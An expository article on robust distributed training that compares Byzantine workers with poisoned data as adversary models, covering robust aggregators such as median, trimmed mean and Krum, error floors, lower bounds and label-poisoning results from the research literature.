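# Byzantine workers and contaminated training examples as models of a poisoning adversary

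## Two kinds of adversary and the training process they attack

Robust training studies how to fit a machine-learning model when someone may have tampered with part of the process. Most of its results guarantee that the trained model's error stays below a certain bound as long as the adversary controls no more than a certain share of the system. These guarantees depend on how the adversary is defined, and two research traditions define it differently. In the tradition that grew out of distributed computing, the adversary controls whole machines, which may send anything in every round of training. In the one that grew out of statistics, the adversary controls a fraction of the individual training examples. An intermediate kind of adversary chooses the data on some machines but cannot change the software that runs there.

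### One round of distributed gradient descent

A model has a vector of parameters, θ, and a loss function that measures how badly the model fits a given example. The gradient of the loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step against the gradient lowers it. When the data outgrow one computer, or when their owners want to keep them at home, developers split the work among n machines ("workers") with m examples each, and a central server coordinates them. Round t runs as follows:

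1. The server broadcasts the current parameters θ_t to all workers.
2. Each worker i computes the gradient g_i of the loss at θ_t on its own examples and sends it back.
3. The server averages the n gradients and steps against the average: θ_{t+1} = θ_t − γ · (g_1 + … + g_n)/n, where γ is the step size.

After T rounds the server stops and keeps the result. This procedure is distributed gradient descent. It becomes *stochastic* when each worker uses one or a few randomly drawn examples per round instead of all m, which takes less computation but adds noise. The procedure works well if every worker cooperates, but the server receives only n vectors and never sees the examples. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) points out that nobody in the system can check whether a worker computed its vector from real data.

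The adversary gains no extra power by withholding messages, because the rounds are synchronous and the server knows when a message is missing. Blanchard and colleagues let the server use a zero vector in place of the missing message. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, conclude that the silent machine is faulty.

### What one message does to an average, and to a median

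Suppose three workers train a model with a single parameter, and their honest gradients are 2, 3 and 4, which average to 3. If an adversary takes over the third worker and sends −14 instead of 4, the average becomes (2 + 3 − 14)/3 = −3, and the server takes a step of the same length in the opposite direction. The third worker can make the average equal any value U by sending 3U − 5. Blanchard and colleagues proved more generally that if the server combines the messages with any fixed non-zero weights, a single worker who knows the other messages can make the server output any vector.

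The median of −14, 2 and 3 is 2. If the adversary sends a million instead, the median is 3. Whatever the third worker sends, the median stays between the two honest values. More generally, with n workers, of which f are corrupted, the median stays within the range of the honest values as long as n > 2f. To compute the trimmed mean, the server sorts the numbers, discards the f smallest and the f largest, and averages the remaining n − 2f. With three workers and f = 1, only one number remains, so the trimmed mean equals the median. For gradients with many coordinates, the server applies either rule to each coordinate separately. A rule of this kind, used instead of the plain average, is called a robust aggregator.

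The adversary can still move the output to 2 or 3, away from the honest average of 2.5. How far it can move the output depends on how far apart the honest gradients are, and most of the theory follows from this.

Blanchard and colleagues showed that one plausible rule, in which the server picks the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, tolerates one corrupted worker but fails against two. The first corrupted worker sends a very distant vector, which shifts the mean of all the vectors, and the second sends that mean, which has the smallest sum. Their own rule, Krum, scores each vector only by its distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of workers and f the number that may be corrupted, so distant vectors no longer count. Krum requires 2f + 2 < n.

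### Four adversaries

Peter Huber introduced the weakest of the four, Huber contamination, in robust statistics in 1964. Each example comes from the true distribution with probability 1 − ε and, with probability ε, from a distribution that the adversary has picked. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an adversary who may know the true distribution and the learning algorithm, but must choose the bad distribution before anyone draws the sample. The bad examples are independent of one another. A slightly stronger adversary, the oblivious adversary, may coordinate the bad examples but still has to commit in advance.

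Under strong contamination, the adversary sees the whole clean sample before choosing which fraction ε of it to replace. Its choice of which good examples to delete can therefore depend on the sample, whereas an oblivious adversary in effect deletes at random. This extra knowledge does not increase the number of samples needed to estimate a mean, though Canonne and colleagues found a related testing problem where it does. In both cases, an honest worker computes on the contaminated dataset, and one bad example among m enters that worker's gradient with weight 1/m.

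A poisoned worker is a machine that runs its software as intended on a local dataset chosen entirely by the adversary. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars et al., 2026) assumes that the adversary knows the distributions from which the honest workers draw their data and fixes the poisoned datasets before training begins. Every message from a poisoned worker is a true gradient of the loss on some set of examples, which limits what the adversary can do. With the one-parameter loss (θ − x)², a worker holding the false example x = 10 pulls θ towards 10, but the pull weakens as θ gets close and reverses if θ overshoots. A worker that could send any message could keep pushing θ in the same direction with the same force indefinitely.

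That freedom defines the Byzantine worker. The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), who imagined generals besieging a city and trying to agree on an order while traitors among them spread confusion. They were concerned with components that give conflicting information to different parts of a computer system. Blanchard and colleagues applied the idea to stochastic gradient descent. In training with a central server, a worker has only one recipient, so it cannot send conflicting messages to different recipients, but it can still send arbitrary content. Blanchard and colleagues also assumed that the Byzantine workers collude, and that they know the aggregation rule and the vectors that the honest workers send in the same round. They assumed that only the server is reliable.

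| | Huber contamination | Strong contamination | Poisoned worker | Byzantine worker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is corrupted | Single examples | Single examples | The whole dataset of a worker | The messages of a worker |
| What the fraction counts | ε: the chance that any one example is bad | ε: the exact share of examples replaced | δ = f/n: the share of workers | δ = f/n: the share of workers |
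| What the adversary knows | The true distribution and the algorithm | Those, and the whole clean sample | The algorithm and the honest workers' distributions | Everything, including this round's honest messages |
| When it must commit | Before the sample exists | After seeing the sample, before training | Before training | Never; it chooses afresh each round |
| Whether the corruption persists | Yes, as long as training reuses the sample | Yes, as long as training reuses the sample | Yes: same workers, same data | Same workers, new messages each round |

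The last row gives the standard versions.

### Which adversary contains which

A guarantee against one adversary also holds against any weaker adversary whose attacks the first could carry out. For contaminated examples, strong contamination includes oblivious contamination, which includes Huber's model except for the technicality that Huber's number of bad examples is random and can slightly exceed its average. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* that Byzantine failure includes data poisoning, since a Byzantine worker can always send the gradient of a poisoned dataset.

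Whether a Byzantine guarantee covers contaminated examples depends on which workers hold them. If the same f workers hold them all, a guarantee against f Byzantine workers applies, because Byzantine workers could send the same gradients. But suppose there are 100 workers with 1,000 examples each, and the adversary replaces one example at every worker, which is 0.1% of the data. No worker now sends the gradient of its clean data, so all 100 count as corrupted (f = 100) and no theorem about f Byzantine workers applies.

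The reverse containment holds only in part. An adversary who may replace any fraction ε = δ of all the examples can concentrate the replacements on f workers and so reproduce f poisoned workers, but not f Byzantine workers, whose messages need not be the gradient of anything. If the limit applies to each worker separately, with at most εm bad examples at each, the adversary cannot reproduce even one poisoned worker.

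Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) tested a related problem in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*. They trained a small neural network on images of handwritten digits, with 20 gradient vectors per round. When they replaced 6 of the 20 with an enormous multiple of the reversed honest gradient, plain averaging failed but Krum still converged. When they instead manipulated part of every vector, all 20 counted as Byzantine, while Krum's condition allows at most 8. Krum then got stuck at bad solutions whatever number of corrupted workers they declared. The rules that withstood this attack work coordinate by coordinate. The experiment is an analogy, since the corruption was spread across coordinates rather than examples, but it violated the same assumption that n − f of the messages are entirely clean.

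Farhadkhani and colleagues therefore treat bad examples at every worker as a separate case, with its own error term and an additional robust step inside each worker.

The two traditions coincide in one setting. In *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) give each worker a single data point x_i and the loss ‖θ − x_i‖². The parameter that minimises the honest workers' total loss is then the mean of the clean points, and a faulty worker is an outlier in the sample. Corrupting a worker's data is the same as corrupting one example when m, the number of examples per worker, is 1, but the two models diverge as m grows.

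### Noise, heterogeneity and the shape of the loss

Honest gradients differ for two reasons, which are treated separately in the theory. Q_i is the average loss of worker i, and Q is the average of the Q_i over the honest workers. Q excludes the corrupted workers because the goal is to do well on honest data.

Gradient noise, σ, measures the spread between one worker's examples. The mean squared distance between the gradient on a random example and the worker's average gradient ∇Q_i is at most σ². Heterogeneity, ζ, measures the spread between workers. The average of ‖∇Q_i − ∇Q‖² over the honest workers is at most ζ². If the workers are hospitals, σ reflects how much patients vary within one hospital, and ζ reflects how much the typical patient differs between hospitals. Averaging over many examples or rounds reduces the noise but not the heterogeneity, and a server that has only the gradients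 can mistake an unusual honest hospital for a corrupted one.

What can be guaranteed also depends on the shape of the loss. Nearly all results assume a smooth loss, meaning that the gradient changes at most L times as fast as the parameters do. Smooth losses are further divided into a few standard classes.

- A loss is *convex* if the straight line between two points of its graph never runs below the graph. It then has no false valleys: wherever the gradient is zero, the loss is at its global minimum.
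- It is *strongly convex* with constant μ > 0 if it also curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount: ⟨∇Q(θ) − ∇Q(θ′), θ − θ′⟩ ≥ μ‖θ − θ′‖² for any two settings θ and θ′. Then the minimum is unique.
- It is a *PL loss*, after Polyak and Łojasiewicz, if ‖∇Q(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ(Q(θ) − Q*), where Q* is the lowest value of Q. In words, the gradient can be small only where the loss is already near its minimum. Every strongly convex loss satisfies this, and so do some losses that are not convex.

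Neural network losses generally belong to none of these classes, and finding the global minimum of an arbitrary non-convex loss is NP-hard. Theorists therefore aim for a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, or in practice for a point where ‖∇Q‖² is at most some target accuracy a. Even a stationary point can be a poor model. For a PL loss, they can use the stronger requirement that Q − Q* be at most a.

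### What a robust aggregator guarantees

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, gave the definition that most later work uses. An aggregator F is robust against f corrupted workers with coefficient κ if, for any n vectors x_1, …, x_n and any group S of n − f of them with mean x̄_S,

‖F(x_1, …, x_n) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (the average of ‖x_i − x̄_S‖² over i in S).

The squared error is at most κ times the spread of the honest gradients. The definition quantifies over *any* group because the server does not know which workers are honest, so the bound has to hold for every group that might be. The plain average satisfies it for no finite κ once f ≥ 1. (Boudou and colleagues use a stricter form, in which the right-hand side contains only the spread along the single worst direction.)

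One can find κ by hand for the median of three numbers. The spread of any two of the numbers is the square of half the gap between them, and the median of all three is never further than half that gap from their midpoint, so κ = 1. The general formulas of Allouah and colleagues give 16 if one treats the rule as a median and 12 if one treats it as a trimmed mean. These formulas give valid upper bounds, but the bounds can be far above the true value. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, raised a related objection to the published bounds for Krum and proposed judging each rule by κ*, the smallest coefficient for which the inequality holds.

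With many workers, a single Byzantine worker can move the median much further than the trimmed mean. If 50 honest workers send −1 and 50 send +1, the honest mean is 0 and the spread is 1. If one Byzantine worker also sends +1, the median of the 101 numbers jumps to 1, while the trimmed mean, which drops one number from each end, is 1/99. Allouah and colleagues proved more generally that the coefficient of the median (and of Krum) never falls below 1/3, however small the corrupted fraction, while that of the trimmed mean shrinks in proportion to f/n. They also found that the median's coefficient shrinks in the same way if the server first replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours.

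The coefficient translates directly into a result about training. When the workers compute full local gradients and the server uses the step size 1/L, Allouah and colleagues showed that after T rounds the procedure has found parameters with

‖∇Q‖² ≤ 4κζ² + 4L(Q(θ_0) − Q*)/T.

The second term shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. The first term does not shrink, so it is an error floor, the part of the error that no further data or training removes. For a PL loss, dividing by 2μ converts this floor into a gap in the loss itself, 2κζ²/μ. If the honest workers all have the same average gradient, ζ is zero and the floor vanishes, even with Byzantine workers in every round. Similarly, in the three-number example, if both honest workers had sent 2.5, the median would have been 2.5 whatever the third worker sent.

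### Why fewer than half the workers may be corrupt

All of this assumes f < n/2, and no aggregator can remove that condition. Suppose four workers report, two of them are corrupt, and the server receives 0, 0, 1, 1. The honest workers may have sent either the zeros or the ones. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which is wrong in at least one of them. The error can be arbitrarily large, because the adversary could have sent a million instead of 1. Liu and colleagues proved the corresponding result for training as a whole, that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee any accuracy when f ≥ n/2. The same limit applies to poisoned workers, because two groups can hold mirror-image datasets just as they can send mirror-image messages. Applied within a single dataset, the argument requires ε < 1/2.

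The limit depends on a trustworthy server that has no reliable data of its own. If the workers instead communicate only with one another, they can again send conflicting messages, as the generals did. Liu and colleagues note that the workers can then simulate a server with a standard broadcast protocol if f < n/3.

Corrupted workers weaken the guarantee even when they make up less than half of the total. Allouah and colleagues proved that every robust aggregator has κ ≥ f/(n − 2f), using an input much like the one above, with n − f zeros and f ones. The zeros might be the honest group, and since they agree perfectly, the aggregator must output 0. But the honest group might instead consist of all f ones and n − 2f of the zeros. Its mean would then be f/(n − f), and the distance from 0 to that mean forces the bound. With 100 workers, the bound is 0.125 for 10 corrupted workers, 2 for 40, and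 24.5 for 49.

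## The case for planning against Byzantine workers

People plan for Byzantine workers because they cannot list in advance everything that may go wrong on a machine. A memory fault may corrupt a gradient, a bug may make a worker send an outdated one, or an intruder may take the machine over or feed it false data. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, count malfunctions, malicious manipulation and poisoned data as causes of Byzantine behaviour. A defence that withstands arbitrary messages covers all of these without a separate analysis for each, as well as attacks nobody has thought of yet. Bareilles and colleagues give a reason to expect such attacks. Neural networks have so many parameters, and respond to them so irregularly, that malicious updates are hard to recognise, which leaves attackers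 a vast choice of strategies.

A Byzantine worker can send whatever a poisoned worker would, so a guarantee against f Byzantine workers also covers f poisoned ones. Impossibility results carry over from poisoned workers to Byzantine ones, so if poisoned workers can force some error on every training method, Byzantine workers can force at least as much.

A defence against Byzantine workers also covers poisoned ones, but it might have to give up accuracy or speed to handle the extra attacks. Critics add that arbitrary behaviour is largely fictitious, because a real worker sees little beyond its own data and cannot know what all the others send. Farhadkhani and colleagues asked whether Byzantine defence is "an overkill" when the real threat is poisoned data, and for a large class of problems they answer no. They first show that f poisoned workers force at least a certain error, and a certain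 number of rounds, on any training method. They then show that one method achieves about the same error in about the same number of rounds against f Byzantine workers. If both results hold, a defence designed only for poisoned workers can be better by at most a constant factor.

### What poisoned workers can force on any method

The result covers L-smooth losses that satisfy the PL condition with constant μ, with gradient noise σ, heterogeneity ζ and f < n/2. In every round, each worker draws one example from its local distribution, computes the gradient, and sends a message that may depend on all the gradients and parameters it has seen. A poisoned worker does the same, but draws from a distribution the adversary chose. The server may process the messages in any way.

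For every such method there are problems on which the expected excess loss stays at least of the order of δζ²/μ. To come within a of this floor, the method needs a number of rounds T at least of the order of

((1 + f)/n) · σ²/(μa) + (L/μ) · log(Q0/a),

where Q0 = Q(θ_0) − Q* is the excess loss at the start.

The floor arises because the server cannot work out which workers are honest. Suppose there are ten workers, two of them poisoned, and a single parameter θ with the loss ½(θ − x)², for which μ = L = 1. Eight workers hold only the example x = 0 and two hold only x = 2. Two explanations fit:

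- The eight workers with zeros are honest, and the adversary planted the 2s. The best parameter is then 0.
- The two workers with 2s are honest, and so are six of the others, while the adversary planted zeros at the remaining two. The best parameter is then the honest mean, 0.5.

Under either explanation, every worker runs its software correctly on the data it holds. The server receives the same gradients at every θ in both cases, however many rounds it runs, so it must end up with the same parameter. The best compromise is 0.25, which gives an excess loss of ½ · 0.25² ≈ 0.03 whichever explanation is true.

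The second explanation is credible only because honest workers may differ. Their gradients then have a variance of 0.75, which is allowed if ζ = 1. With a smaller ζ, the odd examples would have to lie closer to the rest. In general, the f odd workers can hold x = (ζ/μ) · √((n − f)/f). The two candidate optima then lie (ζ/μ) · √(f/(n − f)) apart, and the compromise has an excess loss of (f/(n − f)) · ζ²/(8μ). Farhadkhani and colleagues, who adapted the construction from a 2022 paper by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, scale the loss differently and get a different constant. The construction resembles the argument that every robust aggregator has κ ≥ f/(n − 2f), but it applies to any server, not just one that uses a robust aggregator, and the adversary needs only false data.

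The noise term in T comes from a similar ambiguity, but here the honest workers all draw from the same distribution. Suppose x is either always 0, or 0 except for a huge value that occurs with probability about f/(nT) per draw. If the huge values are real, about f of the n workers will see one during the T rounds. If x is always 0, f poisoned workers can invent huge values at the same rate, so the server cannot tell the two cases apart. A value this rare can be as large as (σ/μ) · √(nT/f) without pushing the noise above σ, so ignoring it can shift the estimated mean by (σ/μ) · √(f/(nT)). The resulting excess loss is of order (f/n) · σ²/(μT), and T must be large enough to bring this below a.

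The remaining parts of the formula would be there without an adversary. The 1 in (1 + f) represents the ordinary statistical error of estimating a mean from nT examples, and gradient methods for PL losses can need (L/μ) · log(Q0/a) steps even when all gradients are exact and all workers are honest.

If all workers are honest, doubling their number halves the number of rounds needed because of noise. Corrupting 10 of 100 workers raises (1 + f)/n from 0.01 to 0.11, which makes the noise term eleven times as large. If the corrupted share stays at 10% as the system grows, this term never falls below 0.1 · σ²/(μa), however many workers join.

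### A method that does as well against Byzantine workers

For the other half of the proof, Farhadkhani and colleagues let the f corrupted workers send anything at all. They analysed a version of stochastic gradient descent that runs as follows in each round:

1. The server broadcasts the current parameters θ_t.
2. Each honest worker draws one new example and computes its gradient g_t.
3. The worker blends this gradient into a running average of its past gradients, called its momentum: m_t = β_t · m_{t−1} + (1 − β_t) · g_t, where β_t lies between 0 and 1. It sends m_t to the server. Byzantine workers send whatever they like.
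4. The server combines the n messages with the coordinate-wise trimmed mean.
5. The server steps against this trimmed mean with step size γ_t.

Runs of up to 54L/μ rounds use the constant step size 1/(18L) and no momentum. (The theorem gives the threshold as 54μ/L, but the lemma behind it gives 54L/μ.) Longer runs keep that step size for the first half, then shrink it to γ_t = 1/(18L + (μ/6)(t − T/2 + 1)). The momentum weight is β_t = 1 − 18L · γ_{t−1}, so momentum is practically off during the first half and grows during the second. With L = μ = 1 and T = 1,200, β_t ends near 0.85, and each message then averages roughly the last six or seven gradients.

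Momentum matters because the error of a trimmed mean depends on how far apart the honest messages are. The gradient on a single example is noisy, and a Byzantine worker can hide a harmful message within that noise. Averaging over rounds brings the honest messages closer together and weakens attacks that a corrupted worker spreads thinly over many rounds. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) proved in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that without momentum the noise itself can leave a permanent error of the order of κσ²/μ for a PL loss, where κ is the aggregator's robustness coefficient. But momentum also mixes in gradients from earlier parameters, which are slightly out of date. These gradients stay nearly accurate when the steps are small, so the workers can give them more weight once the server reduces its step size.

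The proof follows a single quantity, V_t. It consists of the excess loss, plus suitably scaled terms for the spread of the honest momenta and for the distance between their mean and the true gradient. From one round to the next,

V_{t+1} ≤ (1 − μγ_t/3) · V_t + 27L · (κ + 1/(n − f)) · σ²γ_t² + (3/2) · κζ²γ_t,

where κ = (6f/(n − 2f)) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) for the trimmed mean. Each round removes a share μγ_t/3 of V_t, while noise and heterogeneity add something back. The contribution of noise shrinks with the square of the step size, so with small enough steps it becomes negligible. The contribution of heterogeneity shrinks only in proportion to the step size, exactly as the removal does. Smaller steps therefore cannot improve the balance between them, which settles at V = 9κζ²/(2μ). After T rounds, the expected excess loss is at most

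(7/6) · Q0 · exp(−μT/(108L)) + (κ + 1/(n − f)) · 4374 · Lσ²/(μ²T) + 9κζ²/(2μ).

When f is clearly below n/2, κ is of order δ, so the floor is of order δζ²/μ, the same order as for poisoned workers. To get within a distance a of this floor, the method needs on the order of ((1 + f)/n) · (L/μ) · σ²/(μa) + (L/μ) · log(Q0/a) rounds. The best previous analysis for this class of losses needed about 1/√a rounds even with exact gradients.

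An earlier attempt at this comparison, by Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li in 2018, assumed that all honest workers draw from the same distribution. Its lower bound used Gaussian data, but its upper bound required the noise in honest gradients to stay within a fixed range, which Gaussian noise does not. A fixed range weakens the adversary by making Byzantine workers easier to spot.

### How closely the two bounds match

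The bounds on T differ by a factor of L/μ in the noise term. This ratio, the condition number, measures how unevenly the loss curves in different directions, and it equals 1 in the quadratic example behind the lower bound. When L/μ is 1,000, the theorems leave open whether a defence designed only for poisoned workers could finish in a thousandth of the time. Farhadkhani and colleagues conjecture that it could not, and that the slower rate is correct for PL losses. Their upper bound matches the best known result when f = 0. Other researchers have also shown that, without noise, the condition number slows training more for PL losses in general than for strongly convex ones. This evidence is suggestive but not proof. The gap concerns only training time, since the floor contains no factor of L/μ in either bound.

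A further limitation is the large constant factor between the upper and lower bounds. With 100 workers of whom 10 are corrupted, the ambiguity argument gives a lower bound of 0.014 · ζ²/μ on the error, while the theorem for Byzantine workers gives an upper bound of 3.8 · ζ²/μ, about 270 times as much. Loose estimates in the proof probably account for a good part of this gap. But even an aggregator with the smallest possible coefficient, 0.125 here, would only reduce the upper bound to 0.56 · ζ²/μ, still 40 times the lower bound. The claim that Byzantine protection adds no extra error therefore applies only to how the error grows with δ, ζ and μ. A particular system could still do noticeably better with a defence that exploits the limits on poisoned workers.

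### Losses without the PL condition

Neural networks generally do not satisfy the PL condition. Farhadkhani and colleagues say they believe their conclusion holds for a larger class of losses, and for the error floor this follows from existing results. The quadratic loss in the ten-worker example is smooth, so the adversary can use the same example against any method meant to handle all smooth losses. The usual goal for non-convex losses is a small ‖∇Q‖², which equals 0.0625 at the compromise θ = 0.25. In general, it is at least (f/(n − f)) · ζ²/4 under one of the two explanations. Against Byzantine workers, Allouah and colleagues had guaranteed a floor of 4κζ² for full local gradients, and the trimmed mean has a κ of order δ. Both kinds of adversary therefore leave a floor of order δζ² for non-convex losses too.

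The comparison of training times is harder. Ruan and colleagues showed that with momentum, the average of ‖∇Q‖² over T rounds is at most of the order of (Q0 + (1 + κ)σ²)/√T + κζ² against Byzantine workers. Shi and colleagues count how many stochastic gradients each honest worker must compute to bring ‖∇Q‖ within √a of its floor, and arrive at the order of

L · Q0 · (κσ²/a² + σ²/((n − f)a²) + 1/a).

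They prove this as a lower bound and construct a method that attains it up to logarithmic factors. The method uses Nesterov's acceleration, which extrapolates from the last two sets of parameters, and it averages each worker's gradient over a batch of examples to reduce the noise. The term κσ²/a² does not depend on the number of workers, again because a robust aggregator's error depends on the spread of the honest messages, which adding workers does not narrow.

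These lower bounds do not settle the question about poisoned data, however, because in both papers the difficulty comes from the aggregator. Shi and colleagues take the worst aggregator that satisfies the robustness definition with a given coefficient. Ruan and colleagues construct one that makes the largest permitted error in every round, always steering training towards the minimum of a skewed loss. This shows that κ alone cannot support a better guarantee, but not that poisoned workers could slow down a server that uses the best possible rule. For non-convex losses, the claim that Byzantine protection takes no extra time is still unproved.

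The strongly convex case is not fully settled either. Shi and colleagues reduce the noise-free part of the training time in this case from order L/μ to order √(L/μ), up to logarithms. Their upper bound exceeds their lower bound by a factor of (L/μ)^{3/2} in the noise term and of √(L/μ) in the floor on ‖∇Q‖, although they describe the two bounds as matching.

Ruan and colleagues also object to the assumption, shared by the 2024 result and most of the field, that a single number ζ limits the differences between honest workers at every θ. This assumption fails even for simple least-squares regression. If one worker has the loss θ²/2 and another has 3θ²/2, their gradients are θ and 3θ, and the gap between them grows without limit as θ does. They therefore allow a spread of ζ² + B²‖∇Q‖², where B measures differences of scale (in this example, B = ½ and ζ = 0). The floor on ‖∇Q‖² then rises to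 the order of κζ²/(1 − κB²), and the guarantee requires κB² to stay below a constant. An earlier lower bound they cite grows without limit as the corrupted share approaches 1/(2 + B²), so differences of scale reduce the tolerable share to below one half.

### The price when nobody attacks

"Nothing extra" compares one defence with another. Compared with no defence, robust aggregation reduces accuracy even if every worker is honest. Ruan and colleagues report a 2025 result by Yang and co-authors that gives a lower bound on this loss of accuracy, and a small example shows where the bound comes from. Suppose the server receives eight zeros and two ones and must tolerate two corrupted workers. A robust aggregator has to output 0, as in the argument for κ ≥ f/(n − 2f). If all ten workers are honest, the correct average is 0.2. The squared error, 0.04, is a quarter of the variance of the ten numbers,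 and in general the ratio is f/(n − f). The loss of accuracy depends on how many corrupted workers the server prepares for, whether or not any exist. A server that used such an aggregator only against poisoned data would lose accuracy in the same way.

Ruan and colleagues measured the effect with 17 workers who trained a small neural network on handwritten digits. They first tested four robust aggregators without an attack. When the workers had very different mixtures of digits, all four aggregators did noticeably worse than plain averaging, with or without momentum. When the mixtures were similar but each gradient came from a single image, the aggregators did much worse than averaging if momentum was off and about as well if it was on. The researchers then made four workers Byzantine, with very different mixtures and single-image gradients. Momentum helped under each of three attacks, one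 of which merely flipped the labels of the training images, but the aggregators still did worse than a baseline that averaged only the honest workers. A larger network trained on colour photographs gave the same pattern.

### Targeted attacks and reused examples

All these bounds measure the average loss on honest data. An adversary may have a narrower goal, such as making the model misread one particular road sign, and may achieve it with little effect on the average loss. Farhadkhani and colleagues considered only untargeted attacks, which try to make the overall error as large as possible. They mention an existing comparison of Byzantine and poisoned workers for targeted attacks, but it covers only training methods without any robust step. Anyone mainly worried about targeted attacks therefore cannot yet use the 2024 theorem to argue that protecting against Byzantine workers has no downside.

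The theorem also assumes that honest workers draw a fresh example in every round. Real workers usually go through a fixed set of m examples many times, so the model may fit those examples better than new ones. Boudou and colleagues proved that Byzantine workers can widen this gap more than poisoned workers can.

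## The case for assuming that workers compute honestly on poisoned data

The difference arises because a poisoned worker's messages are all gradients of the same loss on the same dataset, so they must be consistent with one another. Boudou and colleagues compare two training runs that differ in a single honest example. If the loss is smooth, a poisoned worker sends nearly the same gradient in both runs while their parameters stay close, which limits how fast it can drive the parameters apart. A Byzantine worker doesn't have this limit, because it can send unrelated vectors in the two runs.

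A defence built for arbitrary messages does not use these limits. It may discard an honest worker whose data are unusual, and so lose information that no other worker holds. This loss is hard to justify if the attacker controls only data. For example, users of an organisation's email system may sabotage its spam filter by marking spam as legitimate, without access to the software that computes the gradients.

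Boudou and colleagues also point to zero-knowledge proofs as a way to enforce honest computation. Such a proof lets a worker convince the server that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The worker commits to a dataset before training, then proves that it computed each message correctly from that dataset and that the data lie within a permitted range. False data within the range would still pass these checks, so the server needs some protection against poisoning, but not against arbitrary messages.

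### Why the plain average can win

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, show how much the restriction to honest computation can matter. Their poisoned workers run the software correctly on examples with genuine features, such as the pixels of an image, but any share of the labels may be false. The key assumption is that each poisoned worker's average gradient stays within a fixed distance A of the honest average ∇Q at every setting of the parameters. Byzantine workers can violate this bound for any A.

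Peng and colleagues prove that the assumption holds for softmax regression, a linear model that scores each of K classes and converts the scores into probabilities. For an example with features x and label y, the gradient with respect to the weights of class k is (p_k − 1)·x if y = k and p_k·x otherwise, where p_k is the predicted probability of class k. The factor in front of x lies between −1 and 1, so a false label can change the gradient's direction but cannot make it longer than x. If all features are non-negative, as pixel values are, A is at most 2√K times the length of the longest average feature vector at any worker.

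When A is bounded, the mean of the f poisoned messages lies within A of the honest mean. These messages make up a share δ = f/n of the total, so the attack can shift the plain average by at most δA from the honest mean. With one poisoned worker in ten, the shift is at most 0.1A. Peng and colleagues prove that training with the plain average leaves an error floor on ‖∇Q‖² of order δ²A². Their method uses momentum, which makes the contribution of gradient noise shrink as 1/√T.

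This bound holds for any δ below 1, even when most workers are poisoned. It is consistent with the rule that fewer than half may be corrupt, because the proof of that rule assumes the adversary can send messages of any size. Under label poisoning, the error is limited from the start, although with six in ten workers poisoned, an error floor of 0.36A² may still be too high to be useful in practice.

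For robust aggregators, Peng and colleagues measure heterogeneity by ζ_max, the largest distance between any honest worker's average gradient and ∇Q. This is at least as large as ζ, which averages over the honest workers. They call an aggregator ρ-robust if the distance from its output to the mean of the honest messages is always at most ρ times the largest distance from any honest message to that mean. The floor is then of order ρ²ζ_max², with the same constant factor as for the plain average, so the average has the better guarantee whenever δA < ρζ_max.

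Peng and colleagues show that every robust aggregator has ρ ≥ δ/(1 − 2δ) when δ is below one third, and ρ ≥ 1 for larger δ. With one corrupted worker in ten, ρ is at least 0.125, so the plain average has the better guarantee whenever A is below 1.25ζ_max. The published coefficients are larger. For the trimmed mean, the coefficient is 3δ/(1 − 2δ) times the square root of the number of parameters or of honest workers, whichever is smaller. With nine honest workers this is 1.125, so the plain average has the better guarantee up to A = 11.25ζ_max.

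How the plain average compares with a robust aggregator depends on whether A is comparable to ζ_max. When honest workers hold similar data, ζ_max is small and a robust aggregator leaves almost no floor, while the plain average still leaves up to δ²A². At the other extreme, each honest worker holds a single class and no two share one. For softmax regression, Peng and colleagues prove that ζ_max is then at least (1 − 1/(n − f))(1 − 1/K) times the length of the longest average feature vector among the honest workers. With ten classes and nine honest workers, that factor is 0.8. If the poisoned workers' features are similar in size to the honest ones, A is therefore at most about eight times ζ_max, and in measurements the two are much closer.

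FABA repeatedly removes the message furthest from the average, and centred clipping limits how far a message can lie from a reference point. If A and ζ_max are of the same order, the floors on ‖∇Q‖² are as follows, in units of ζ_max² and without constant factors.

| Aggregator | Order of the floor | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | δ² | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | δ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
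| FABA | δ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.020 | 9 |
| Centred clipping | δ | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Lower bound for any method | δ² | 0.01 | 0.09 |

For the trimmed mean, the entry also omits the factor that grows with the number of parameters or honest workers. The lower bound comes from a pair of explanations like those in the ten-worker example, but with false labels only. Peng and colleagues show that every method that runs without advance knowledge of which workers are honest leaves a floor of at least δ²/8 times the smaller of A² and ζ_max².

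These floors are consistent with the floor of order δζ² that poisoned workers can force on any method, though they may seem lower, because ζ_max exceeds ζ when a few honest workers differ strongly from the rest. If a share δ of the workers accounts for all the differences, ζ² is about δζ_max², so δ²ζ_max² is about δζ². The result therefore does not contradict the 2024 optimality result for Byzantine defences. When δ is small, the plain average improves on the trimmed mean mainly by a constant factor, which does not appear in an order-of-magnitude analysis but may affect a trained model.

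An idealised case shows where that factor comes from. Ten honest workers each hold images of a different digit, and a certain pixel has brightness 1 in the sevens and 0 in all other images. Before training, the model gives every digit a probability of 0.1. For the weight that connects this pixel to the class "seven", the worker with the sevens sends a gradient of −0.9 and the other nine send 0. The average is −0.09, so the weight moves in the right direction. A trimmed mean that drops the smallest and the largest value drops the −0.9, which comes from the only worker with relevant evidence, so it outputs 0 and the weight never moves.

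### Accuracy under label flipping

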